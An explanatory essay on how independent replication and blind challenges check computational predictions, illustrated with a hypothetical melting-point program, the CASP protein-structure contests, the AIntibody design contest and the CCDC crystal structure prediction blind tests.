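# Independent replication and blind challenges as checks on computational predictions and evaluations

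## What each kind of outside check can show

Independent checking of computed results means that people other than the authors test a computer program's output. That output may be a prediction, such as the shape of a protein, or a score, such as the share of exam questions that an AI model answers correctly. Outsiders can run the authors' program again, write their own, vary the settings, or ask for predictions of something that nobody has yet disclosed, but each method can reveal only some kinds of fault.

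Suppose a chemist writes a program that predicts a compound's melting point from its structure. She sets the program's few adjustable numbers with the help of a handbook of measured melting points. She then compares its predictions with the handbook values for 50 compounds and publishes an average error of 11 degrees. Anyone who wants to use the program has to decide how much to trust that figure.

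### Why authors are poor judges of their own computations

The simplest problem is a bug. Sainani (2011), in a piece on errors in biomedical computing, describes researchers who accidentally shifted cells in a spreadsheet, so that every gene label was off by one. The same mistake in the chemist's file would pair each compound with its neighbour's melting point, and she would probably notice because the errors would be enormous. A bug that makes the program look better can go unnoticed for much longer, since people look for bugs when a result disappoints them. In *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021) describe how researchers tend to investigate a bad result from their own method but accept one from a competitor's.

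Tuning can make a program look more accurate than it is, even if the code has no mistakes. Suppose that the chemist tries twenty versions of her program, each with a true average error of 15 degrees. Luck in the choice of the 50 compounds moves each version's measured error up or down, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. If the twenty scores vary independently, the best will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations below 15, or a little over 11. She publishes that version in good faith, and on new compounds its error goes back to 15. (Versions of one program tend to err together, so the best score would in practice be closer to 15.) This is a form of overfitting, because she has picked the version that happened to suit those 50 compounds.

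Leakage has a similar effect. Schwartz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critical assessment in the age of AI*, use the term "data leakage" for unknowingly testing a method on data used to train it. For example, ten of the chemist's 50 test compounds might also appear, under different chemical names, in the data she used to set the adjustable numbers. Schwartz and colleagues add that even a hidden test becomes less useful if developers can submit to it repeatedly, because they learn a little about the answers each time.

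The choice of what to report can also make a method look better than it is. The chemist may know that her program does well on flat, rigid molecules and badly on long, floppy ones, and fill her table with the flat ones. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe, 2026) quotes the statistician Bradley Efron, who thought it "very difficult to run an honest simulation comparison". He considered it easy to cheat without meaning to, by picking favourable examples or taking less trouble over the old method than over the new one.

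Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky (2011), in *The self-assessment trap*, surveyed 57 papers whose authors had assessed their own methods. In all 57, the authors' method came first on at least one measure or data set. Most papers that claimed the best performance used only one or two measures. When a paper used more than two, most methods no longer came first on all of them. Norel and colleagues put part of the blame on journals and referees, who require authors to compare their method with others and so make them "judge, jury and executioner". A Simply Statistics blog post, also titled *The self-assessment trap* (2011), describes a genomics meeting where speaker after speaker presented software for aligning short stretches of DNA. In every table, the speaker's own program came first and a program named Bowtie came second, so the blogger concluded that Bowtie was the best.

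Journals may reject papers whose new methods lose, which would keep those papers out of the survey, so a count of zero out of 57 does not by itself prove that authors slant their tests. Stolovitzky also had some interest in the remedy, having helped to develop DREAM, a series of blind challenges in biology. Buchka and colleagues got closer to the cause. In 27 papers on software that cleans up raw data from one type of DNA chip, they found 19 pairs of methods that appeared together both in the paper introducing the newer one and in at least one later paper by people who had developed neither. The newer method won 18 of 19 comparisons (94.7%) in the introducing papers and 49.5 of 77 (64.3%, counting a tie as half) in the later ones.

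Newer methods were therefore somewhat better on average, though much less reliably than their own papers reported. The size of the gap is uncertain because Buchka and colleagues did not search the literature systematically, the person who extracted the results knew which papers were which, and the comparisons were too interdependent for a confidence interval. Selective publication could also explain part of the gap, since a method that wins partly by luck gets published and then does worse in later comparisons. Either way, a reader choosing software has reason to discount a new method's reported advantage. *Putting benchmarks in their rightful place* (Peters, Brenner and colleagues, 2018) notes that essentially every paper on a new method claims to beat all the others, and that these claims cannot all be correct.

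### Reproduction, replication and their neighbours

The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) is the usual reference for these two terms. It defines reproducibility as getting consistent results using the same input data, code, methods, computational steps and conditions of analysis. Replicability means getting consistent results across studies that address the same scientific question, each of which has gathered its own data.

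A colleague who runs the chemist's program on her handbook file and also gets an error of 11 degrees has reproduced her result. In many such cases the National Academies would expect agreement almost to the last bit. A second laboratory that measures 50 other compounds, compares the measurements with predictions and finds an error of 12 degrees has replicated her result. Here the agreement is approximate, because both figures are somewhat uncertain. Often a calculation leaves nothing new to measure, and researchers then also speak of replication when a second group gets the same answer from a program it built independently.

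Barba (2018) surveyed many disciplines and found that some make no distinction between the two words, some use them as defined above and some reverse them. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in computer science, reversed them when it introduced badges for its articles in 2016, using "replicability" for results obtained with the original authors' code and "reproducibility" for results obtained with newly written code. A claim that someone "replicated" a computation therefore means little unless the reader knows whose code they ran.

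Robustness is the degree to which a result holds up under other defensible choices. The handbook may list several measurements for one compound, and the chemist could use the mean, the median or the most recent. She could include or exclude compounds that decompose as they melt, and she could fit her adjustable numbers in four reasonable ways. That makes 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 combinations. If the average error runs from 11 to 19 degrees across them, the published 11 was the most favorable of 24 defensible results. Running all the combinations and reporting the whole spread is called a multiverse analysis.

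Engineers also distinguish verification from validation. Verification means checking whether the program computes its model correctly, which the chemist can do on a simple crystal whose equations she can solve by hand. Validation means checking whether the model matches the world, which requires real melting points. A program can pass verification even if its equations are wrong. It can also pass validation despite a bug, if she has tuned the adjustable parameters until they cancel the bug's effect on her 50 compounds.

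### Blind tests

In a blind challenge, predictors submit their answers before they can know the correct ones. For example, an organiser might have a laboratory measure the melting points of 50 newly made compounds, keep the values secret, publish only the structures and set a deadline for predictions. If the chemist's program achieved its 11-degree error through a lucky choice among twenty versions, its error on these compounds will be about 15 degrees. Schwartz and colleagues trace the format in computing to the Text REtrieval Conference of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The best-known example is CASP, the contest in predicting protein structures.

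A held-out set serves the same purpose with existing data. It consists of test questions that the organisers keep from the people who build the system. *Toward better benchmarking*, on contests in cancer genomics, describes the usual three parts of the data: one for developing the method, one for feedback during the contest and one withheld for the final scoring. A held-out set gives weaker protection than a measurement nobody has made yet, because the chemist's rivals may have seen the "secret" melting points in an old journal or trained their programs on a database that contains them.

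The scoring also needs protection from bias. An independent assessor scores the predictions but does not compete and has no stake in who wins. *Towards a Rigorous Assessment of Systems Biology Models* reports that DREAM also assessed predictions without knowledge of the participants' methods or identities. Even scoring melting-point predictions takes judgment, because someone has to decide how to treat a compound that chars before it melts, and a competitor would know which decision favored their own entry.

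Blinded analysis instead hides the analysts' own result from them. Suppose the chemist wants to know whether her program's predictions run too high or too low on average. Before she starts, a colleague adds the same secret number of degrees to every measured value. She can still see the scatter, throw out faulty measurements and choose how to average, but she cannot see whether a decision moves the answer towards the one she hopes for. Once she has settled on a method, the colleague reveals the number and she subtracts it. The technique needs no answer key, so it is useful when nobody knows the truth, but it does not protect against bugs.

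### Which check finds which fault

The table sets five faults against four checks. "Overfitting" includes leakage, and "sweep of settings" means a run through all defensible choices.

| Fault | Rerunning the code | An independent code | A blind challenge | A sweep of settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | Rarely: the same bug gives the same number | Yes, unless both codes contain it | Partly: the score suffers, the cause stays hidden | Rarely: only if some setting gives absurd results |
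| Overfitting | No | Partly: only if its builders fit it afresh and test it on new data | Yes | Partly: the good score vanishes when a setting moves |
| Selective reporting | Partly: only if the archive holds the unreported runs | Partly: only if outsiders choose the test cases | Yes, if organisers choose the cases and publish every score | Yes, for the choices in the sweep |
| Assumption shared by everyone | No | No, if the new code rests on it too | Yes, if the answer key does not depend on it | Only if the assumption is one of the settings |
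| Wrong answer key | No | Partly: codes that agree with each other against the key raise suspicion | No: correct predictions count as errors | No, unless the sweep includes other keys |

Rerunning the code is worth doing first, even though it is a weak test of whether a result is true. It takes little effort, shows whether the published number came from the published program, and gives outsiders the materials they need for the other checks.

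The bottom two rows are harder. If every melting-point program treated molecules as rigid, five groups could write their programs independently, agree within 2 degrees, and all be 20 degrees too high. The National Academies illustrate this with an archery target on which the arrows sit close together but far from the bull's eye. Agreement among programs measures only their precision, and judging their accuracy requires a known standard. A blind challenge supplies one, but the organisers would see all five programs miss in the same direction, and they would see the same thing if the laboratory had measured impure samples, which melt at lower temperatures than pure ones. Only a new measurement can distinguish between the two explanations.

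A blind challenge will not expose a shared assumption that is also built into its answer key. Schwartz and colleagues give an example from software that combines several kinds of measurement on cells. A common benchmark is based on the assumption that the different kinds of data have the same underlying distribution, so the program that makes them overlap most gets the top score, even if it discards real differences.

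### What "independent" requires

Peng and colleagues, whom the National Academies quote, wanted important results confirmed by independent investigators using independent data, analytical methods, laboratories and instruments. For computed results, this means separate people, code, data, funding and incentives, and a check can easily meet some of these requirements but not others. A chemist's former student may share her habits when checking her work. A program written from scratch may call the same numerical library as hers and so have the same bug. Two laboratories may take their melting points from the same handbook.

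Money and incentives are harder to inspect. Buchka and colleagues admit that they could not verify that the authors they classed as neutral were so, because they knew nothing of those authors' friendships and had not checked for overlaps between long author lists. An assessor whom the chemist pays has a reason to be lenient. A rival has a reason to be harsh, so his finding that her program fails deserves as much suspicion as the chemist's own claim that it works.

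Bartoš and colleagues point out that outside testers may also set up a method badly, because researchers know other people's methods less well than their own. If an outsider gets an error of 25 degrees from the chemist's program, the program may have a real weakness or the outsider may have misread the manual, and the chemist will suggest the second explanation. Blind challenges avoid most of this dispute because developers run their own programs, while other people hold the answers and do the scoring. For setting up a benchmark, Bartoš and colleagues suggest "adversarial collaboration", in which people with opposing views design the test together so that none of them can skew it.

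### Access and compute

The checks so far assume that the outsider can get the program and has the resources to run it. An outside evaluator's access level is what he may see and do, from sending questions to a public product up to examining a system's internals. If the chemist sells her program as a web service, an outsider can send it structures and collect melting points, but he cannot rerun her fit, vary its settings or find out which compounds she trained it on. Schwartz and colleagues describe this situation for large commercial AI models, whose makers often treat the training data as a trade secret. They ask makers of closed models to provide certificates of the training data, logs of evaluations and audits for leakage. Unless somebody else audits the certificates and logs, outsiders must still rely on the maker's own account.

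Keeping the test data secret is also a problem. *Trust, Reproducibility, and Progress* (Andreoletti, Mangul and colleagues, 2025) describes "model-to-data" testing, in which developers send their program into a secure environment and the test data never leave it. This works if the developer is willing to hand over the program. Otherwise, the test questions have to be sent to the developer's computers, and keeping them secret then depends on the developer's promises.

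A compute budget is the processor time or money allowed for producing a result. Andreoletti and colleagues list the cost of evaluating large models as one barrier to taking part in challenges. Schwartz and colleagues think that validation by the accepted standards may already cost more than universities can pay. One standard test is to remove a component and retrain the model to see what that component contributed, which they consider infeasible for the largest models.

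Suppose each melting point takes 1,000 processor-hours, so the chemist used 50,000 for her 50 compounds, and an outsider has only 5,000. He can test five compounds with full-length runs. But the scatter of an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so it rises from her 2 degrees to more than 6, and he cannot tell an error of 11 degrees from one of 15. Or he can test all 50 with runs a tenth as long. If the predictions then come out badly, she can say that his runs were too short, and he does not have enough processor time to show that she is wrong.

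## Blind prediction of protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does in a cell. Laboratories determine the shape by scattering X-rays off crystals, imaging frozen samples with an electron microscope (cryo-EM) or using nuclear magnetic resonance. All three methods take time and money, so researchers have long tried to compute the shape from the amino acid sequence alone. CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, began in 1994 as a blind challenge for programs that do this and has run every two years since. In the early 1990s, before CASP, several groups were working on such programs and people judged them ad hoc, according to *AIntibody*, a plan by Erasmus, Spector and colleagues for a similar contest in antibody design.

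### One round, step by step

CASP uses the delay between solving a structure and publishing it. Experimentalists tell the organisers about structures they expect to make public within a few months. Alexander, Lepore and colleagues (2021) report in *Target highlights in CASP14* that 39 research groups from 15 countries offered 65 proteins and complexes (several molecules bound together) for the 2020 round. Some of this work was still in progress. The organisers released all 65 as targets but later cancelled eight because the laboratories did not solve those structures in time.

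The organisers publish each target's sequence and withhold its structure. For CASP17, the 2026 round, they scheduled the first targets for the last week of April and the last for 31 July, according to the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17* (2026). Automatic servers have three days to return a model, and groups that add human judgment have three weeks. Each may send up to five models per target, but the assessors give priority to the one that the group puts first, so that a group cannot make five different guesses and take credit for the luckiest.

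Many proteins work as complexes of several chains, and a predictor has to know the stoichiometry, which is the number of copies of each chain in the complex. CASP17 withheld the stoichiometry at first, then released the same targets again with it included.

Independent assessors compare the models with the experimental structures without knowing who made which model. Assessors may not compete in the category they judge, and entrants may not write to them directly. The assessors may introduce new measures, but where possible they also apply those of the previous round, so readers can see how much the change of criteria altered the ranking. Entrants must describe their method in an abstract. If they don't, the assessors give them no recognition and the organisers do not let them speak at the conference.

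### What GDT_TS measures

The usual score for a single chain is GDT_TS (global distance test, total score). A program lays the predicted chain over the experimental one and measures how far the central carbon atom of each residue (amino acid) is from its experimental position. It finds the largest percentage of residues that it can bring within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), then does the same for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. GDT_TS is the average of the four percentages. A model with 60% of its residues within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 90% within 4 and 100% within 8 has a GDT_TS of (60 + 80 + 90 + 100) / 4 = 82.5.

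The wider cutoffs give partial credit, so a model with the right overall fold scores well even if its details are inaccurate. The score also weights all residues equally. If 5 residues in 100 are badly misplaced, the model loses only about five points, even if a drug would bind to those five.

One target in CASP14 was a protein that the chickenpox virus uses to fuse with human cells. The best server model scored 90, with a typical error of 1.56 ångströms over the whole chain. But in the two regions where a protective antibody binds the protein, Alexander and colleagues found errors of 5.05 and 3.06 ångströms. Other entrants had to predict the viral protein with the antibody attached, and none put the antibody in the right place. The two best models still scored about 0.76 out of 1 on a measure of similarity across the whole complex, because the viral protein has 931 residues and the antibody's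 two chains have 128 and 107. The researchers who had solved the structure knew which contacts mattered and checked them.

### From AlphaFold2 to the plateau of CASP16

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold won CASP in 2018, and its successor AlphaFold2 won in 2020 by a wide margin. One of the 2020 targets was p140, a protein from the tail of a virus that infects bacteria. AlphaFold2's best model of p140 scored 83, 18 points higher than any other entrant's. AlphaFold2 was also far ahead on p132, a neighbouring protein in the same tail, with a best score of 95.

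The highlights paper also gives scores for the best and second-best models of 15 single chains. The median score is 93.0 for the best models and 86.4 for the second-best. The two models were within 11 points on ten of the chains, so the difference between the medians understates the gap on the other five, which ranged from 23 to 35 points. For a domain (a compactly folded section of a protein) that binds an unusual DNA base, the best model scored 96.1 and the next 61.0. The 15 chains are not a random sample, since they come from laboratories that contributed to the paper, but the gaps are too large for luck to explain, and the blind format rules out tuning to the answers.

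Experimentalists also began to use the models. Five CASP14 targets are missing from the highlights paper because their laboratories solved the structures with the help of CASP predictions. This is strong evidence that the predictions were good, although it makes those five experimental structures slightly less independent of the predictions. A laboratory that starts from a predicted structure can carry some of the prediction's errors into the final structure, though the X-ray data should expose a badly wrong prediction.

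Predictions of protein complexes improved greatly at CASP15 in 2022. In 2024, more than 100 groups submitted over 120,000 models for CASP16, and the organisers now describe its results as suggesting a plateau. Predictions of single domains have little room left to improve. The *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* found that entrants had not missed any target's fold, and that progress since CASP15 was "very subtle". In the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *groups analysis*, the official ranking for the round, the leading entry averaged a GDT_TS of 87.6 over 84 domains and scored above 80 on 69 of them.

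Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, likewise consider predicting the backbone of single proteins largely solved. They still see difficulties with local details, irregular regions and the effects of mutations. Mutation effects matter to medical users, who often want to know how changing one amino acid affects a protein whose normal structure they already have.

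Results were much worse for other molecules. CASP16's deep-learning models of ligands, which are small molecules such as drugs that bind to a protein, often fell short of experimental accuracy, especially when no similar complex was already known. The Protein Structure Prediction Center calls immune complexes, such as an antibody bound to its target, a "major failure area", though it found two approaches promising.

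Blind tests have contradicted published claims most clearly for RNA and DNA, whose structures some researchers said deep learning had solved. According to the organisers, CASP16 and a later contest on the data-science site Kaggle showed that deep-learning methods were usually no better than classical ones, and that both failed badly when no related structure was known. A program tested on molecules that resemble its training data can look excellent, and its developers may not notice how much its accuracy depends on that resemblance. The finding about RNA and DNA dates from 2024, however, and the organisers add that new methods are appearing fast.

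### CASP17 and a claim from Tianjin

The organisers built CASP17 around these weak spots. Its categories cover immune complexes, ligands, nucleic acids, proteins that switch between several shapes, and difficult proteins such as those in cell membranes. It also tests whether programs can estimate their own errors. The prediction season was over by 11 September 2026. The Prediction Center planned to post the assessors' results on 29 November, the day before the conference was due to open.

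On 30 November, Mao and Yang (2026) reported in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin had taken several first places in an international competition, including those for single proteins, stoichiometry, immune complexes, protein complexes overall and the estimation of model accuracy. For complexes of proteins with nucleic acids, Mao and Yang reported a first place only among the servers.

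The team did take part. The Protein Structure Prediction Center's *Summary of prediction receiving status for servers at Prediction Center* lists six servers under the name Zheng, and Wei Zheng of Nankai is one of the team's two leaders. He is also the contact for Nankai University's *MIEnsembles-Server*, a CASP17 entry that has the initials NSCC beside the university's name. A good result would not be surprising, since an entry called Zheng-Server came fourth in the CASP16 ranking of single domains, half a point of GDT_TS behind the leader.

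The first places have not been checked against the assessors' rankings, which would confirm or refute them. Xinhua's source was the supercomputing centre, which was half of the winning team, so the results are self-reported. CASP has many categories, two stages for complexes and several measures for each, so it produces many first places, and a team that announces its own results can choose which ones to mention.

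### What the better-equipped entrants have

CASP gives all entrants the same deadline but does not limit how much computing they use, so its rankings reflect both how good a method is and how much computing the entrant can afford.

To prepare a typical entry, a group searches sequence databases for relatives of the target and lines them up in a multiple sequence alignment. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together across many species, they probably touch in the folded protein, and AlphaFold draws much of its information from such patterns. The group then runs AlphaFold or a similar program, perhaps thousands of times with different settings, and picks five models to submit. A group with more money can search more databases and run the program more often.

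The number of runs matters most for hard complexes, where correct models may be rare. If one run in 1,000 gets a complex right, a group that does 100 runs has about a 10% chance of producing a correct model. A group that does 8,000 runs will almost certainly produce at least one, and should expect about eight. It still has to identify them, since five models picked at random from the 8,000 would have only about a 0.5% chance of including a correct one.

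The Tianjin team's system, EnsembleFold, uses extra computing power at each of these steps. As Mao and Yang describe it, the system widens the search for evolutionary relatives, runs several prediction engines in parallel and then evaluates the candidates to choose among them. The team adapted it to an exascale Tianhe machine, which can perform roughly a billion billion operations a second. If its wins are confirmed, they will show that the whole combination works. To learn how much of the advantage came from the machine, someone would also have to enter a version of the same system that uses a small fraction of the computing time.

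MassiveFold is CASP's main attempt to narrow the gap in computing power between entrants. Its team runs AlphaFold-based programs at large scale and gives all entrants the resulting models, so that a group with one computer can at least compete at selecting the best ones. In CASP16 it supplied about 8,000 models per target. *Highlights of Model Quality Assessment in CASP16* (Fadini, 2025) describes a related challenge in which entrants had to find the best five among thousands of MassiveFold models. CASP16 also tried to reduce differences in the first step, producing alignments, by asking entrants for an extra model built only from alignments that the organisers provided.

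The assessors of single proteins learned little from either levelling experiment. Few groups took part, and the assessors also blamed flaws in the design. They found that most groups were still poor at ranking their own models, which suggests that some of the computing power used to generate candidates is wasted.

The shared models also have limits. In CASP17 they became available only in the second stage, after the organisers had revealed the stoichiometry and the servers' deadline had passed. Servers therefore could not use them, and nobody could use them in the first stage, where the Tianjin team claims some of its wins. Even 8,000 AlphaFold models will not include the right arrangement of an antibody and its target if AlphaFold never produces it. Organisers can also share models much more easily than they can share the experience of a laboratory that has entered many rounds. Abriata and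 Dal Peraro note that AlphaFold-based methods did best on complexes when experts guided them or when servers such as those of the Yang and Zheng groups enhanced them.

### Few targets, donated by others

CASP has far more participating groups than targets. The Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17 in numbers* (2026) lists, as of mid-season, 269 registered groups and almost 26,000 submissions for 31 protein targets in the first stage, 35 RNA targets and 5 targets that combine proteins with nucleic acids. With so few targets, luck affects which groups rank highest.

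In the CASP16 ranking for single domains, the first four entries had average scores of 87.6, 87.6, 87.1 and 87.1, and the leader had the best model for only 6 of the 84 domains. If 100 equally good groups had scores that varied independently by about 5 points from one domain to the next, their averages over 84 domains would scatter by about half a point, and the luckiest group would finish more than a point above the middle of the field. The order of the four entries is therefore weak evidence of which program is best. The fact that the top three all came from the Yang lab, and that the assessors found them consistently ahead, is stronger evidence, although entries from one laboratory probably share many of their methods.

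The targets are also limited to the proteins whose structures laboratories happen to be solving that summer. A protein that nobody can crystallise or image will never be a target, so CASP cannot measure how well programs do on such proteins. Some targets are easy because structures of related proteins are already public. For the chickenpox protein, the databases held structures of the same protein from other herpesviruses. The CASP17 organisers asked for the types of target they needed, including viral proteins and immune complexes, but they depended on laboratories having them and being willing to wait before releasing the structures.

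Timing also causes problems. Some laboratories now solve nucleic-acid structures so quickly that the organisers planned a shorter window for predicting them, which favours groups with fast computers. A program released just after one round cannot be entered until the next, up to two years later.

The contest also needs money, and its listed sponsor is the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences. If that support ended and a company in the field paid instead, the new sponsor could have a stake in the results. DeepMind, for example, made AlphaFold, the most famous winner in CASP's history. Most leading entrants build on its software, and its researcher John Jumper sits on CASP's advisory board. However, Erasmus and colleagues note that AlphaFold has not competed since 2020, and assessors who do not know whose models they are scoring would find it hard to favour anyone. A bigger worry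 is that the contest could stop. There were two earlier contests in predicting antibody structures, but nobody has held one since 2014.

### Winning programs that outsiders cannot rerun

A blind challenge can show that a program works without showing how it works. CASP's abstracts describe each method in words, but another laboratory cannot use an abstract to reproduce the result, test the method on other proteins or find out which component mattered.

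DeepMind released AlphaFold 3 in 2024, during CASP16, but at first kept its weights confidential. Without the weights, which are the numbers set by training, nobody else could run the program themselves. Many CASP16 entrants still worked AlphaFold 3 into their own methods. The assessors found it better than AlphaFold2, especially at estimating its own confidence and therefore at choosing among predicted structures. DeepMind had just released the source code when the assessors wrote, and they hoped that users would now be able to improve it.

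Scientists can now download the weights for some non-commercial uses, but only "at Google DeepMind's sole discretion", according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's work on AI for science, told *Nature* that the company had to balance scientists' access against its parent Alphabet's wish to pursue commercial drug discovery through a subsidiary, Isomorphic Labs.

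The biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi had worried since AlphaFold's first victory that industry would do the best research and leave universities "mere breadcrumbs". In 2021 he co-founded OpenFold, which rebuilds AlphaFold's methods and publicly releases the models, source code and full training data. The computing needed to train such a model costs millions of dollars, and drug companies that did not want to depend on Google funded the project. In return, they get early access and some say over what it works on.

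An independent rebuild of this kind is a form of replication. If OpenFold's model performs as well as AlphaFold's, the published method was sufficient to produce that performance without any undisclosed ingredient. If it performs worse, the cause is harder to identify, because the rebuilders may have had less computing power or misread a detail. An open version also lets outsiders test what each component contributes.

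The rebuild is already the basis for new closed models. IRIB News' *هوش مصنوعی با دادههای محرمانه، سرعت کشف دارو را افزایش میدهد*, a Persian article citing *Nature*, reports that a consortium of drug companies trained OpenFold3, the project's counterpart to AlphaFold 3, on more than 20,000 of their own unpublished structures. The resulting model reportedly did much better than models trained on public data. Outsiders can inspect the program but not the private structures, so they cannot repeat the training or check whether the test structures resembled the private ones. OpenBind, a project with British government funding, aims to close part of the gap between public and private data by publishing thousands of new structures.

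### AIntibody: making the answers after the deadline

CASP entrants predict the shape of an existing protein, a problem with a more or less definite answer. Antibody designers look for new proteins, and many different sequences might work. Organisers cannot obtain the answers in advance and withhold them, because nobody has made the molecules. For AIntibody, which the antibody company Specifica and a large group of firms and universities announced in 2024, laboratories therefore make and test whatever the entrants submit.

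The target in the first contest was the part of the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2 that attaches to human cells. Erasmus and colleagues set three tasks, all based on unpublished data from laboratory selections of antibodies. In the first, entrants had to improve antibodies by combining and altering short loops that touch the virus. In the second, they had to pick the tightest binders from a list of existing sequences. In the third, they had to design sequences that did not occur in the data. Entrants had 14 days from receiving the data, so that they would not have time to run their own experiments.

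After the deadline, one company was to make the antibodies and pass them on under code numbers. A second was to measure how tightly each one bound. A third was to run five tests of developability, which is whether an antibody has the stability and other properties a drug needs. A design had to pass at least three of these tests. The results were then to be compared with antibodies that Specifica's scientists had already obtained by ordinary laboratory selection. This comparison matters more to a drug company than the ranking of the programs, because the best program in the contest may still be worse than the existing method.

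This design avoids the leakage that can spoil a held-out set. *Ginkgo Datapoints Antibody Developability Competition outcomes* describes the more conventional format. In late 2025 the competition's organisers gave 113 teams public data on 246 antibodies and scored their predictions on 80 others whose values they kept hidden. The teams' programs consistently did better on the public data than on the hidden antibodies, a sign of overfitting. The competition tested how well teams could predict the properties of given antibodies, which is a different skill from designing a good one.

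Making designed antibodies for testing is expensive. Entrants in AIntibody paid 120 dollars for each antibody, which the organisers describe as a heavily discounted price, and the contest had room for 1,000. At that price, a university group with 6,000 dollars could test 50 designs. A company could test several hundred and would have a better chance of including one exceptional binder, even if its program was no better.

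The choice of target made the tasks easier than most real ones. The organisers picked SARS-CoV-2 partly because there was already so much public data on antibodies against it, and they called this the best possible scenario for the programs. Good results would therefore be weak evidence that the programs work on a target few people have studied, and bad results would be hard to blame on a lack of data.

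The rules on publication are weaker than CASP's. Each entrant learns its own rank, but the organisers publish the scores without names. The winner of each task must describe its algorithm, though it may do so anonymously and need not release its code. The other entrants only have to provide a sentence about their methods. Companies can therefore choose to announce only their good results.

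## Blind tests of crystal structure prediction

Crystal structure prediction means working out how copies of a small molecule will pack together in a solid, starting from a diagram that shows only how the molecule's atoms are bonded. The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre (CCDC), which maintains a large database of crystal structures, has held seven blind tests since 1999. In the latest test, entrants ranked identical lists of structures and reported how much computing time they used. The results therefore partly show how much of a good result comes from computing power, a question CASP leaves open.

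### Why packing matters to a drug maker

Many compounds can crystallise in more than one form, called polymorphs. Polymorphs of a drug can dissolve at different rates, which affects how much of it reaches the bloodstream. The worst case for a company is that a more stable form appears after the drug is on sale and the old form becomes hard to make. This happened with the HIV drug ritonavir, and its maker had to redesign the whole manufacturing process. *The seventh blind test of crystal structure prediction* (Hunnisett, Francia and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the most stable form is still undiscovered for 15–45% of drug compounds in late development.

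A program generates many possible packings and then ranks them by energy, because the packing with the lowest energy should be the most stable. Ranking is difficult because the energies of a compound's polymorphs typically differ by only 1–2 kilojoules per mole (kJ/mol), and almost always by less than 8. The standard quantum-mechanical method, density functional theory (DFT), computes the energy from the distribution of the electrons and has an error of about 3 kJ/mol.

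Suppose that two forms are really 1.5 kJ/mol apart, and that a method's error on the difference is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 kJ/mol. The method reverses the order if its error exceeds 1.5 kJ/mol in the wrong direction, so the chance of a correct order is Φ(1.5/3) = Φ(0.5), or about 69%, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time, so one correct ordering is weak evidence that a method works. To be right 95% of the time, the method would need a standard deviation of about 0.9 kJ/mol.

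### The first six tests

For each test, laboratories supply structures they have solved but not published. Entrants get the diagrams and, according to CCDC's *CSP Blind Tests*, have a year to submit predictions. In the first five tests, they could submit only three structures per target.

*The seventh blind test of crystal structure prediction* (Hunnisett, Nyman and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on generating candidates, reviews the earlier rounds. In the second test, in 2001, several groups correctly predicted the crystal structures of the two small, rigid molecules, but nobody predicted that of a larger molecule with a freely rotating part. Most entrants also failed on flexible molecules in the third test. Afterwards Bouke van Eijck, an entrant, compared the submitted lists for two rigid molecules and found that most structures in one group's list were missing from the others', so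 the searches were incomplete even for easy molecules.

In the fourth test, in 2007, Marcus Neumann, Frank Leusen and John Kendrick ranked the correct structure first for all four targets. They were the first entrants to apply DFT to the whole repeating crystal, with a correction for the weak attraction between molecules. Their method needed far more computing than any other in the test, so they could use it on only a limited number of candidates per molecule. They later applied it to the targets of the first three tests and ranked eight of ten structures first, although by then the answers were public.

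Other groups adopted whole-crystal DFT for the fifth test, which included the first large, flexible, drug-like molecule. The results persuaded the largest drug companies to start using crystal structure prediction. In the sixth test, which ended in 2015, at least one entrant found each target except for one polymorph of a drug candidate.

### Finding the candidates

The seventh test ran from October 2020 to June 2022. The organisers chose seven targets in consultation with an outside referee, Richard Cooper of Oxford University. To judge what would be difficult, they showed people who had taken part in earlier tests some molecules from the public database, but none of the final targets.

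The organisers also divided the test into two phases. When a group fails a one-stage test, it may be unclear whether it missed the right structure in its search or ranked it too low. In the first phase, 22 groups submitted up to 1,500 structures per target, and the organisers checked only whether the experimental structures were among them.

Success depended heavily on the molecule. Eight groups generated both target forms of molecule XXXI, a small agrochemical with three rotatable bonds. For XXXII, a drug candidate with eleven rotatable bonds, only two of 13 groups found both known forms: the company XtalPi and a group led by Neumann, who now works at the company Avant-garde Materials Simulation. One form of XXXII repeats a pair of molecules in slightly different positions, and only seven groups had searched for packings with more than one independent molecule, partly because such searches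 are expensive. For XXXIII, a salt, four of 14 groups found both forms.

Another target, XXX, was a crystal containing two compounds. The organisers told entrants that it occurs in two of three possible mixing ratios and asked which two. Seven of 13 groups answered correctly, but guessing would have produced about four correct answers, and two of the seven had only counted the places where the molecules could form hydrogen bonds.

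Two targets had problems. Researchers outside the test published the structure of XXVIII, a copper compound, while the test was running, so that part was no longer blind. The scoring of XXVII, a molecule meant for electronics, was wrong at first because CCDC's own comparison program stopped early on highly symmetrical molecules. It found only one possible match among all the submissions, but other comparison programs then found further close matches. After CCDC corrected its program, six groups turned out to have generated the right structure. Without the other programs, the organisers might have wrongly reported that five of those groups had failed.

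### The same lists for everyone

In the second phase, 22 groups, including some that had not taken part in the first, ranked the same lists of structures for five of the targets. Each list contained 500 structures, except those for XXVII and XXXI, which contained 100 so that groups with limited resources could take part.

The organisers built the lists from the first-phase submissions. They represented each known form with the closest prediction instead of the laboratory's structure, so the right answer did not stand out. They also added predictions that resembled forms known only from a blurred X-ray pattern. For the rest, they pooled all submissions, grouped similar structures and drew one at random from each of the largest groups, about 2,000 in total. They then cut these to 100 or 500, taking half from the lowest third of the energy range and a quarter from each of the other thirds.

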